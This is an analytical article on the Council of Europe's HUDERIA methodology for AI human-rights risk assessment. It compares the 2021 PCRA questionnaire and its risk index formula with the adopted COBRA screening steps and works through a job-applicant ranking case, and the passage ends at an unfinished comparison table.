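# Context-Based Risk Analysis in the Council of Europe's HUDERIA Methodology

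## Where the analysis came from and how it relates to the AI treaty

Context-based risk analysis is the screening stage of HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for judging what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A full assessment is slow and requires specialists in law and technology, and often consultation with the people the system would affect. Screening comes first so that a team can find out early whether its system needs one. The team can stop there if the system is harmless, or may conclude that nobody should build the system if it looks dangerous enough.

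The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that has worked mainly on human rights since 1949. The European Court of Human Rights is part of it. It is separate from the European Union, which has 27 member states, and unlike the EU it cannot make law for its members. Instead, it drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and publishes non-binding guidance. Its AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, obliges governments to manage the risks of AI systems, and HUDERIA is guidance on one way of doing so. HUDERIA's first designers meant it to help people comply with a treaty that did not yet exist, but the texts the Council eventually adopted link the two much more loosely.

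### From feasibility study to adopted method

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the member governments' decision-making body, asked an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it could contain. CAHAI adopted the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* on 17 December 2020. The *Feasibility Study* recommended a legal response to fill the gaps in existing law and contained the main argument for looking at context. It described AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that their effects on people depend not only on their design but also on their data, their purpose, the scale of their deployment, and the organisation and laws around them. Scale alone can make an accurate system harmful, since an error rate close to zero can still hurt thousands of people when the system deals with millions. If that is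 right, a technical description cannot show how risky a system is, and whoever screens it has to ask where it will be used and on whom.

The study also called for a "uniform model" of human rights impact assessment for AI, according to *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. CAHAI's Policy Development Group took this up in 2021. The first draft of the Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* is dated 11 March of that year, and the second 21 May. The group then asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn the outline into something a project team could use.

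David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Morgan Briggs and Cami Rincon of the Institute wrote the proposal, which the Council of Europe received in September 2021. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) starts by listing the four tasks the outline had set them. They had to combine the established practice of human rights due diligence with newer methods of algorithmic impact assessment, and provide precautionary measures for high risks that nobody could mitigate. They also had to keep the effort in proportion to the danger and find a way to grade how likely and how extensive the risks were. These last two tasks became part of the screening stage.

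Their framework, HUDERAF, had four parts:

- The Preliminary Context-Based Risk Analysis (PCRA) was the screening stage, a long questionnaire that produced a risk score.
- The stakeholder engagement process helped a team decide whom to consult and how closely.
- The impact assessment, which the proposal called HUDERIA, was the detailed study of possible harms, and it included a plan for mitigating them.
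- The assurance case (HUDERAC) was a structured argument, with evidence, that the team had met goals such as safety and fairness.

Leslie and colleagues wanted their work to help organisations comply with a binding legal framework. In December 2021 CAHAI adopted its final paper on what such a framework might contain, and the Committee of Ministers instructed a successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to write the treaty. The CAI's mandate also included a legally non-binding method of risk and impact assessment to support the treaty's implementation.

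Papers from that period are worded more firmly than the final text. In the Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022), the CAI's secretariat promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" for identifying systems likely to pose significant risks. A draft Council of Europe methodology, put online by the civil liberties group Statewatch, was meant to set out the procedures that anyone building, buying or using AI in sensitive areas should have in place.

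The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. Its screening stage is called context-based risk analysis (COBRA). COBRA developed from the PCRA, which remained a proposal. It keeps many of the PCRA's ideas but is a different instrument, with four steps and no fixed score.

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) described the COBRA process but did not include the questions to go with it. It refers repeatedly to "COBRA Resources", each time with a note that the CAI would write them in 2025. The CAI adopted these lists of questions and examples on 5 November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026. In April 2026 both texts appeared in one volume, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). At that point, screening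 was the only stage of HUDERIA with its own working materials. The volume still lacked the equivalent resources for stakeholder engagement and the guidance on who is responsible for what, which another committee, the CDNET, was due to produce during 2026.

### The names

HUDERIA is the name most likely to mislead, because it has had two meanings. In the 2021 proposal, it meant the impact assessment, which was one of four parts. Since 2024, it has meant the Council of Europe's whole method, including screening. Screening therefore came before a HUDERIA in the 2021 sense, but is now normally its first step.

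| Task | Turing Institute proposal (2021) | Council of Europe method (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole framework | HUDERAF | HUDERIA |
| Screening | PCRA | COBRA |
| Consulting affected people | Stakeholder engagement process | Stakeholder engagement process |
| Detailed assessment of harms | HUDERIA | Risk and impact assessment |
| Planning how to reduce harms | Inside HUDERIA | Mitigation plan |
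| Showing by evidence that goals are met | Assurance case (HUDERAC) | No separate part |

The HUDERIA Methodology is the document that describes the process in general terms. The HUDERIA Model is the collection of supporting documents, which so far contains only the COBRA resources.

The adopted method also has four parts, but it drops the assurance case and makes the mitigation plan, previously a product of the impact assessment, the fourth part. An assurance case would have required a team to argue to outsiders, with evidence, that it had dealt with the risks successfully. A mitigation plan records only what the team intends to do about each risk and who will do it. The adopted method calls for monitoring and repeated review, which can reveal that a measure has failed, but it does not require anyone to assemble the results into a case that others can check.

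### What the treaty requires

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The European Union and eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the negotiations. The treaty imposes duties on the states and organisations that become parties to it, but not directly on companies.

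Chapter V of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) is devoted to risk management and consists of a single article, Article 16. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "maintain" means that a state whose existing law already meets this requirement need not pass new legislation.

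Article 16 also requires the measures to account for a system's context and intended use, how severe and probable its impacts are and, where appropriate, the views of the people whose rights are at stake. The measures must apply repeatedly over the system's life, include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, require tests before first use and again after any significant modification. Parties must also seek to ensure that adverse impacts are adequately addressed.

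All these measures are to be "graduated and differentiated", meaning heavier for more dangerous systems and lighter for the rest. This is the treaty's closest link to a screening stage, because adjusting the effort to the risk requires estimating the risk first. But the team that builds the system does not have to make that estimate. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), a government can sort AI systems into risk classes by regulation, have developers and users assess individual systems, or combine the two by requiring individual assessments only for certain classes.

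Each party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, including contractors and privately run public services. For the rest of the private sector, a party must "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose, and it must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations in full, including Chapter V, or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures need not involve legislation and can be voluntary. In a country that chooses the second option, a bank or a recruitment firm might never face a duty modelled on Article 16.

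The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still governs those security activities. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The treaty bans no use of AI. Article 16(4) requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure where it considers a use incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. The explanatory report reserves bans and moratoria for unacceptable risks and suggests that governments first look for ways to mitigate the risk. It also recommends public consultation and review procedures that let a government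 lift a ban once the danger has receded. A government that considers the question in good faith and prohibits nothing has therefore complied.

The treaty is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed the European Union and 20 states as signatories. Fifteen of those states belong to the Council of Europe. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

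The same register records how three signatories intend to treat private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do the same through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures.

### HUDERIA's legal standing

The 2024 Methodology describes HUDERIA as stand-alone guidance that has no legal effect, is not mandatory, and is not "an interpretive aid" for the treaty. The legal study *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply to the Convention, starting with the ordinary meaning of its words. If a dispute arises over what counts as taking "due account" of severity, neither side should be able to settle it by citing COBRA's definition. The explanatory report has no binding authority on interpretation either, but it has a higher standing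 than HUDERIA because its stated purpose is to help people understand the treaty.

The preface to the COBRA resources in the 2026 volume goes further. It says that HUDERIA has "a facilitative role" but is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". It also says that the resources are not examples of best practice and do not set minimum standards. This position differs greatly from the 2021 proposal, whose stated purpose was to help with compliance, and to a lesser extent from the CAI's mandate.

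Parties may still use HUDERIA in whole or in part, adapt it, or choose or develop another method. Whichever method they use, they must fully meet their obligations under the treaty, including what the Methodology calls the "baseline" in Chapter V. A state therefore breaches no obligation by ignoring HUDERIA, and having its agencies complete every COBRA list does not by itself show that it complies.

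A party can use the method to help it meet a duty under the treaty, even though the method is not a means of implementing the treaty. Both can be true if what counts as implementation is the state's own act. Suppose a government issues a circular telling its ministries to run COBRA before they buy an AI system. The explanatory report accepts circulars and other administrative measures as ways of giving effect to the treaty, so the circular could be part of how that state carries out Article 16, with COBRA supplying only the content. The independent oversight mechanism that each party must have would judge the circular, and what the ministries did under it, against the treaty.

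Such a government could use the analysis early on to examine a system's context and intended use, make a first estimate of severity and probability, and decide how much further assessment the system needs. The records of the analysis could also form part of the documentation that the treaty requires. The analysis would not cover testing a system, monitoring it in service or repairing harm already done, so the government would need the later parts of HUDERIA or its own rules for those duties.

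COBRA could also inform governments' decisions about bans, but only through the findings of individual teams. During triage, a team may find that its own system is incompatible with human rights and abandon it. Under Article 16, governments consider whole uses of AI rather than single systems. If several teams reached the same conclusion about the same kind of system, that would be good evidence for a ban, but a government would learn of it only if somebody collected the results, and HUDERIA does not require anyone to submit them.

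## The 2021 version: questions, warnings and a risk score

A team would fill in the PCRA while planning its system. Leslie and colleagues designed it as an interactive form with 106 questions, and simple rules turn the answers into a report. The report lists warnings about the system and its setting, scores the harms the system might cause and recommends how much further work the team should do. COBRA has no such score. In a note to CAHAI's reviewers, the PCRA's designers called finding a metric "a thorny endeavour" and asked them to examine that part closely.

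### Preparing the answers

Before opening the form, the team writes a project summary report, which involves four activities. First, the team describes what the system is for, who is building it, how far people will control its output, where the data comes from, and how many people it would reach if the project grew as hoped. It then lists the people and organisations concerned, separating "rights-holders", whom the system may harm, from "duty-bearers", who have responsibilities towards them, such as the company or public authority. It also notes which rights-holders are especially vulnerable. Next, it goes through a table of principles, from human dignity to the rule of law, and writes down how the system could affect each one, including if it failed or somebody used it for another purpose. Last, it records who is responsible for what in each phase and whether anyone could trace those people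 if the system did harm.

The team can write the first version of the summary from planning documents and desk research. It later consults the people affected and revises the summary based on their comments, keeping dated versions. The first set of answers may therefore be based on the team's own view of people it has not yet spoken to.

### Risk factors and warnings

The team uses the first 66 questions to look for risk factors, which are features associated with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. Leslie and colleagues took the idea from medicine and public health. A history of heavy regulation in a sector counts as a risk factor, for example. Regulation does not cause the harm, but governments tend to regulate sectors where mistakes hurt people.

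The questions cover the system's use, its data, the choice of goal, the model's design and output, the people who will operate the system, and the rights at stake. They focus on these practical matters rather than technical specifications so that the form can work for any kind of algorithm.

Each warning marks a risk factor as moderate, major or prohibitive. A moderate factor means a risk that the team can reduce to a broadly acceptable level, and a major factor means a significant risk that the team can still reduce to a tolerable level. A prohibitive factor calls for preventive action, because nothing the team could do would reduce the possible harm enough. Each factor is also either circumstantial, if it comes from outside the project and the team has little control over it, or modifiable, if it comes from the team's own practices.

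Questions 2 and 3 show how the branching works:

| Answer | Question 2: could the system significantly or disproportionately affect vulnerable groups in its sector? | Question 3: has the team established that the system has a legal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Major circumstantial factor | No message |
| No | No message | "STOP": prohibitive circumstantial factor |
| Unsure | Find out before going further, then revise the form | "STOP" until the team has found out |

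A "yes" to Question 2 also produces instructions for later stages. In the impact assessment, the team must concentrate on fairness, non-discrimination and inclusion. In the assurance case, it must show what it did about them, including how it reduced bias. These instructions are probably the most useful thing about the first part of the form, since a team that knows little about human rights law learns early which questions it will have to answer.

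The "STOP" message tells the team not to proceed without a legal basis, but the user can still continue with the form. The same option appears if the system is on the list of prohibited uses in the EU's AI regulation, which was only a draft in 2021. Letting people finish the questionnaire does no harm in itself, and the remaining answers may help them redesign the system. The final report repeats the warning and puts it ahead of every other task, but the form cannot enforce it.

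Many of the modifiable factors depend on what the team intends to do. Question 19, for instance, is about whether the team will introduce security measures proportionate to the threat of hacking and other attacks. "Yes, we have plans in place to do this" produces no message, while "We had not considered it, but may do this" produces a major factor. A team can therefore avoid the warning by saying it has plans, and at the planning stage it has little else to offer. Under the 2021 framework, the team would later have to show evidence in the assurance case that it had carried out those plans.

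### The risk index number

In the second part of the form, the team estimates the likelihood and potential gravity of 20 harms, including humiliation, loss of life, discrimination, interference with elections and denial of a fair trial. The team may answer "not applicable" only if it is certain that the harm cannot arise. If it answers "unsure", it gets an instruction to find out instead of a score.

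Every other answer leads to a risk index number (RIN), which is a simple sum:

**RIN = gravity + people affected + likelihood**

| Component | Lowest band | Second band | Third band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Moderate or minor: 1 | Serious: 2 | Critical: 3 | Catastrophic: 4 |
| People affected | Up to 10,000: 0.5 | 10,001 to 100,000: 1 | 100,001 to 1 million: 1.5 | Over 1 million: 2 |
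| Likelihood | Unlikely: 1 | Possible: 2 | Likely: 3 | Very likely: 4 |

Severity combines the gravity of a harm with the number of people affected. A serious harm temporarily degrades someone's dignity, autonomy or integrity, or temporarily damages communal life, democracy or the legal order. A critical harm does either of these significantly and lastingly. Catastrophic harms include death, irreversible injury and the loss of liberty. The number of people comes from Question 10 in the first part of the form, where the team estimates how many the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project scaled up as well as it could.

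Scores can range from 2.5 to 10. Each harm's score leads to advice about that harm, and the highest score given to any harm sets the general advice for the project.

| Risk level | RIN | What to examine, with experts and stakeholders | General advice if this is the project's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to 5 | Whether people broadly accept that the risk is low | Targeted measures may be enough if consultation confirms the score |
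| Moderate | 5.5 to 6 | Whether people accept that rating, and whether the risk is tolerable and reducible | Full diligence, though targeted measures may be acceptable after consultation |
| High | 6.5 to 7.5 | Whether the risk is tolerable and reducible | Full diligence and comprehensive stakeholder engagement |
| Very high | 8 and over | Whether the team can make the risk tolerable at all, or must regard it as unacceptable | Full diligence across all risks and comprehensive stakeholder engagement |

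Leslie and colleagues include a sample report for a system that affects between 10,001 and 100,000 people. The team has rated the loss of life or of physical, psychological or moral integrity as catastrophic but only "possible", so the score is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is high. Discrimination scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, or moderate, and humiliation 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, or low. The advice for the whole project depends on the highest score, not the average, so the team should involve affected people throughout, for example as partners in the work.

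Very large projects get additional advice. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people over ten years or more, and at least one harm is "possible", the team should set up an oversight board that represents those people. It should also carry out a complete human rights impact assessment.

The number of people is the only item in the first part of the form that changes the score. A system could have a dozen major risk factors, including the one for vulnerable groups, and still score low if the team judged the resulting harms unlikely. Leslie and colleagues had considered basing the score on the risk factors instead, and told the reviewers that this might still be an attractive option if the RIN proved unsuitable.

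### The reasons behind the formula

Risk analysts usually multiply severity by likelihood. The PCRA adds them because, its designers argue, the categories are roughly logarithmic. Each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, often ten, so adding the steps amounts to multiplying the quantities they represent, just as one can multiply 100 by 1,000 by adding the zeros. The argument fits the bands for the number of people affected, which rise tenfold. It is harder to apply to gravity, since nobody can say whether a critical harm is ten times as bad as a serious one.

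The bands for people affected also rise by only half a point, because Leslie and colleagues regarded numbers as supplementary to gravity and likelihood. One step of gravity therefore counts as much as a hundredfold difference in the number of people affected. A critical harm to 5,000 people has the same severity, 3.5, as a serious harm to 500,000. This weighting is a defensible moral judgement, but using a logarithmic scale does not require it.

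The team has to assume the worst case when it rates gravity. This follows the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay protection when there are reasonable grounds for concern. A team knows little at this early stage, and overestimating the harm leads only to some unnecessary consultation, while underestimating it may lead to people getting hurt. The worst-case rating applies only to this first estimate, and the team revisits it later with the people affected. Leslie and colleagues add that the rating does not imply that one human right ranks above another.

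In UN guidance on human rights, the severity of a harm depends on how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. The PCRA leaves the third element to the impact assessment, when the people affected take part and the team can describe each harm in its setting. Likelihood counts fully in the PCRA, where the aim is to decide how much effort a project needs, but in the impact assessment it is at most a secondary concern once the team has judged severity.

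Assessing reversibility later is reasonable, because whether the harm from a wrongly refused benefit can be repaired depends on how quickly the claimant can appeal and what happens to them in the meantime. But the definitions of gravity already distinguish temporary, enduring and irreversible harm, so assessing gravity partly involves assessing reversibility.

### Testing the arithmetic

The calculations below are an independent check and do not come from the proposal, but anyone can repeat them from the tables above.

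Among harms that each affect more than a million people, an unlikely catastrophic harm scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and a very likely minor harm scores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Both are rated "high", although by the PCRA's own definition the minor harm does not significantly degrade anybody's dignity or integrity, even temporarily. The advice differs only in that, when a harm with a moderate or high score is unlikely, the team must also confirm with experts and stakeholders that the probability really is low.

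Multiplying the points would have made this worse, because the catastrophe would score 6 × 1 = 6 and the minor harm 3 × 4 = 12. Adding them gives both harms a score of 7 and keeps any catastrophic harm out of the low band, since the lowest possible score for one is 4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. Adding was therefore the better of the two choices for an instrument meant to be cautious about rare disasters.

The formula also conflicts with one of its designers' examples. Leslie and colleagues illustrate their caution in borderline cases with a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people, and they rate the risk high. The formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The difference matters because a moderate score may allow targeted measures, while a high one does not. The discrepancy may be left over from an earlier draft. The question numbers in the sample report do not match the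 form either.

A less obvious problem is that severity outweighs likelihood when someone compares two systems, but not when a team ranks the dangers of its own. Leslie and colleagues say they gave severity extra weight because UN guidance treats it as the "predominant factor" in human rights risk. Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4. But the extra points all come from the number of people affected, which the team gives once for the whole system, so they add the same amount to every harm in a project. The scores for those harms differ only by gravity and likelihood, which both run from 1 to 4 and count equally.

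The four levels also make less difference than they seem to. The general advice for high and very high scores is the same except for the words "across all risks". A very high score does lead the team to consider whether the risk is unacceptable, but only the first part of the form can result in an instruction to stop. A team with a low score still has to consult experts and stakeholders and remain diligent throughout the project. The PCRA can reduce the later work but never eliminate it, which is a serious limitation in a screening tool. A small office that wanted software to book its meeting rooms would have to answer all the questions and then go on to the next stage.

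### Mantelero's criticisms

Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has published the most detailed criticism of the score. He examined it alongside Canadian and Dutch tools in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), while looking for a sound way to assess AI's effects on rights. He calls the whole proposal HUDERIA, but his objections to the scoring concern the PCRA.

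His main complaint is that he finds no explanation of how the index's designers set the relative weights of severity and likelihood. Citing severity as the predominant factor may justify giving it more weight, but does not explain why its maximum should be 6 points and likelihood's 4. He is right, and the equal weighting within a project widens this gap in the reasoning.

Mantelero also objects to counting affected people in absolute numbers. He imagines a health service system that discriminates against patients with a rare disease, of whom there are only 5,000. Even if the system harmed all of them, they would fall into the lowest band, so he would measure the share of the relevant group instead. The example does not quite work with the form as written, because question 10 covers everyone the system affects, and a national health system would probably reach the top band. The objection holds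 for a system used only on those patients. It would get 0.5 points on this question instead of 2, which could lower its total from 8 to 6.5 and its rating from very high risk to high. A percentage would also have a flaw, since harm to all 50 members of a small group would count for more than harm to a tenth of a country. A screening tool could record both the number and the percentage.

He also criticizes some of the definitions. The gravity scale pairs each level of seriousness with a fixed duration, so a critical harm is always enduring, whereas in reality a merely serious harm can be irreversible. The descriptions of the likelihood levels confuse probability with "risk", which already includes severity. Leslie and colleagues took these descriptions partly from a table that Mantelero himself had published with Maria Samantha Esposito in 2021.

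Mantelero also doubts that one fixed matrix can suit every use of AI, and finds the PCRA's matrix oddly polarised, with little room for medium risks. A count of its 36 cells supports him: 9 are low, 7 moderate, 11 high and 9 very high. He also notes that the matrix has no column for a severity of 2. A minor harm to between 10,001 and 100,000 people would get that score, and the formula handles it, so the omission is only in the table.

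His doubts about democracy are harder to answer. He argues that it is difficult to set a benchmark for how democratic a society is and to quantify one AI system's effect on it. The PCRA avoids part of this problem because the team estimates the chance of particular events, such as mass deception during an election or surveillance that deters people from assembling, rather than measuring democracy as a whole. But the team must also decide whether the damage would be serious, critical or catastrophic, and the definitions contain only phrases such as "catastrophic harm to democratic society". Two competent teams could easily differ by a point or two, and a single point can change the risk level.

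Leslie and colleagues anticipated several of these criticisms in the notes to their proposal. They knew the literature on the faults of risk matrices, including poor resolution and inconsistent results, and wrote that they had stress-tested the scores and adjusted them in favour of caution. They also stressed that the result was provisional, that it only set the initial level of effort, and that later consultation would correct it.

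This is a good answer to the criticism that the numbers are coarse, since a rough estimate may be all a team needs at the start. It is less convincing when the score is too low. The amount of consultation depends on the score, so a team that underestimates a danger will also plan less of the work that could reveal its mistake. The requirement to confirm even low scores provides some protection, and is perhaps the best argument for not letting anyone leave the process early.

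In Mantelero's alternative, experts rate each affected right separately, using labels from low to very high instead of numbers. They derive likelihood from the probability of harm and the share of the relevant group exposed to it, and severity from gravity and the effort needed to reverse the damage. They can also redesign the matrix to suit the case. The method considers gravity and reversibility separately and avoids more precision than the evidence can support. But the result depends more heavily on who the experts are, and an outsider would find it harder to catch the kind of error that simple addition reveals in the PCRA.

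## The adopted version: four steps and no fixed score

COBRA is closer to the method Mantelero prefers than to the PCRA, because it prescribes no formula. Its four steps are preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of impacts, and triage.

### Scoping and the lists of risk factors

In preliminary scoping, the team starts with documents it probably already has, such as a business case or project charter, and fills the gaps with desk research. It then describes the system's purpose, setting and data, and how much control people will have over it. It also lists the people the system may affect, noting who is especially vulnerable, and makes an initial outline of the possible harms and of who is responsible for what.

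This is much the same as the 2021 project summary report, but with less instruction. According to the Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting* (2024), the minutes of a session that September, the CAI wanted a core text of no more than 25 pages and asked for the section on the summary report to move to an appendix. Nobody has yet published a template to replace it. The CDNET has templates on its work programme but postponed them in April 2026, as the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records.

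In the second step, the team takes its description through three lists of questions and writes down the risk factors it finds.

| List | Context | Questions | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Application | 10 | Sector, existing regulation, number of people affected, past discrimination, children, the environment |
| B | Design and development | 16 | Alternatives to AI, technical maturity, security, data quality, bias, testing, possible repurposing |
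| C | Deployment | 8 | Personal data, staff training, degree of automation, misuse, closeness to decisions |

The questions are open-ended, and the answers produce no warnings or grades. Nine of the ten questions in list A come with a separate example, such as a bank's tool for predicting which borrowers will default. Only one of the 24 questions in lists B and C has an example, although those lists are more technical and a lawyer or social worker would need examples more there.

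At the CAI's session of May 2025, the EU had already asked for simpler questions that non-experts could use, and for lists that covered assessing risk but not reducing it, according to the Council of Europe's *13th Plenary Meeting* (2025). The final text seems to reflect the request about risk reduction, since several entries in list B explain that monitoring or validation is a safeguard and that only its absence is a risk factor. The wording is still heavy, and one question about performance metrics is more than 50 words long. The European Commission nevertheless told EU governments that the final version took its comments into account, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025), and they raised no reservations.

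### Mapping the impacts

The third step uses two reference tables. Table F divides 35 domains among six sectors: public administration, law enforcement, the administration of justice, democratic processes, prison and probation, and essential private services. Beside each domain are the numbers of the areas of concern that are likely to matter there. The team looks these up in table E, which covers 17 areas:

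- **People and their freedoms:** physical and mental integrity (1), physical liberty and movement (2), privacy (4), equality (5), thought and religion (6), expression (7), assembly and association (8), property (9)
- **Social and cultural life:** education (10), arts, sciences and language (11), labour (12), health and social security (13), children (14), the environment (15)
- **Institutions:** justice (3), democracy (16), the rule of law (17)

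For each area, table E gives a short description, examples of what AI could do, and the treaty articles that may apply. Under privacy, it lists Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. The table also covers the American Convention on Human Rights, which suits a method meant for use beyond Europe.

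Table F works better as a reminder than as a filter. It lists equality beside 34 of the 35 domains, all except manufacturing, so readers learn little about a particular system from seeing equality there.

There is no table D. According to a footnote in the Council of Europe's 2026 volume, the CAI considered a Resource D and left open whether to add one later. The committee's published records do not show what it was. The Council of Europe's 2024 Methodology already referred only to A, B, C, E and F, and the Council's *14th Plenary Meeting* (2025) records that the CAI had drafts of only those five in November 2025. Neither those minutes nor the reports of the three previous sessions mention a Resource D.

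Once the team has chosen the relevant areas, it considers how directly the system influences decisions or actions, and describes each possible impact and whom it would hit hardest. It includes beneficial effects, because a system that hands out something good can still do so unfairly. It then rates each adverse impact on four variables:

- Scale is the seriousness of the harm.
- Scope covers how many people it affects, whether they are vulnerable, and for how long it lasts.
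- Reversibility is how far those people could return to their earlier situation or an equivalent one.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The Council of Europe suggests that teams consider a way to combine the ratings, such as a calculation, a matrix, a set of rules or a reasoned judgement. It gives only brief advice on what the method should achieve. For human rights, the method may take into account both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it may take into account wide and long-lasting effects. A plain average would understate grave harms to a few people, because the small number of victims would partly offset the gravity of the harm.

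### Triage and the zero questions

Triage can end in three ways:

- The team stops the assessment because the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or because the impacts are insignificant or unlikely. The project can go ahead without the later parts of HUDERIA.
- The team abandons the system because its use would be incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
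- The team goes on to further stages, such as consulting the people affected and assessing the harms in detail. How much it does depends on the risk.

The first outcome is carelessly worded. Because impacts need only be insignificant *or* unlikely, a team could stop when a harm is unlikely but disastrous. The PCRA's formula prevented this by keeping every catastrophic harm out of the lowest band. The Methodology adds that serious potential impacts may justify a range of responses. A careful team would give that sentence priority, but the text does not require it to.

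Before deciding, the team considers what the Methodology calls "zero questions", which concern whether to use AI at all:

- Would existing technology or procedures solve the problem better, and how much risk would AI add?
- Would the system meet the needs of the organisation using it?
- Would its effects be fair across the groups concerned?
- Are the available data good and representative enough?
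- Does the organisation have the staff and money to reduce the risks?
- Could somebody misuse the system or apply it to another purpose?

These questions help the team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Compatibility with human rights is a separate test, and a system could pass one and fail the other. Software that identified everyone at a peaceful protest might help the police solve crimes and still be incompatible with freedom of assembly. The Methodology does not rank the two tests. The sensible reading is that incompatibility is decisive, because otherwise it would be just another risk to weigh against the benefits.

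In September 2024, the CAI asked for teams to consider a "zero" question at the end of the analysis. The adopted text moves the questions to triage and lets the team return to them when it plans mitigation. Asking early is an improvement because a team that has spent a year on consultation and testing will find it harder to abandon the project.

### A worked case: ranking job applicants

One example in list A is a regional employment agency that uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to filter and prioritise applicants for short-term public-sector contracts. The agency serves about 10,000 applicants a year. The example illustrates only a "moderate" number of affected people. The further details and all the ratings below are illustrative assumptions.

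**Scoping.** Suppose the agency trained the classifier on its own past hiring decisions, and that its staff receive a ranked list and usually interview the people at the top. The team records this and identifies the groups most at risk, including older applicants, disabled applicants and people with employment gaps. It also notes how the agency, the software supplier and the public bodies doing the hiring divide responsibility.

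**Risk factors.** List A includes two examples very like the team's own system. One is a recruitment tool for the civil service, which can harm vulnerable groups even though recruitment is not a safety-critical sector. The other is a screening program that repeats the discrimination in old hiring data. The team uses list B to check whether the data represent all groups of applicants, and whether a seemingly neutral feature such as an employment gap is a proxy for sex or disability. The main concern in list C is oversight. If staff never look beyond the first 50 names, the classifier has in effect rejected everyone else, and human control is what the resources call "illusory".

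**Mapping.** Table F has two employment entries with the same description. The public-sector entry lists areas 1, 4, 5, 8, 12 and 13, while the private-sector entry lists 2, 4, 5, 10 and 12. For no obvious reason, only the private-sector entry includes education. The agency's team uses the public-sector entry and rates one possible impact in each area it lists.

| Area | Possible impact | Scale | Scope | Reversible? | Probability |
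|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrity and dignity | Applicants get rejections that nobody can explain | Minor | Thousands a year | Easily | Likely |
| 4. Privacy | The classifier infers illness or pregnancy from an application | Serious | Hundreds a year | Hardly | Unlikely |
| 5. Equality | Disabled and older people rank below equally qualified rivals | Critical | Thousands over several years | Partly | Possible |
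| 8. Association | Past trade union work lowers a ranking | Serious | Dozens a year | Partly | Unlikely |
| 12. Labour | Qualified people lose access to public contracts | Serious | Hundreds a year | Partly | Possible |
| 13. Social security | Repeated rejections count against a claim for benefits | Serious | Dozens a year | Mostly, on appeal | Unlikely |

Discrimination is only partly reversible here because the contracts are short. By the time an applicant wins an appeal, the job may be over, and the agency can offer only compensation or a better chance next time. The team might also add democracy (16), which table F omits for employment, because Article 25 of the UN covenant gives citizens access to public service on equal terms. Table E lists that article under democracy.

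**Triage.** In answering the zero questions, the team asks whether a published points system would work as well, with less risk and with reasons that applicants could understand. If so, the team should drop the classifier. If not, the discrimination rating is a good reason to consult applicants and carry out the detailed assessment, with equality as the priority. Nothing in the case so far shows that ranking applicants is in itself incompatible with human rights.

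Under the 2021 formula, assuming the system affects more than 10,000 people over time, the discrimination would score 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, a moderate risk. If the team judged it likely instead of possible, the score would be 7, a high risk. Either way, the agency would have more work to do, as it does under COBRA.

If the team had been optimistic and called the discrimination unlikely, the PCRA score would have been 5, which is low, but the team would still have had to check that rating with experts and the people concerned. Under COBRA, the team could have treated "unlikely" as grounds for stopping, without ever speaking to an applicant.

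### What changed

| | PCRA (2021) | COBRA (adopted version) |
|---|---|---|
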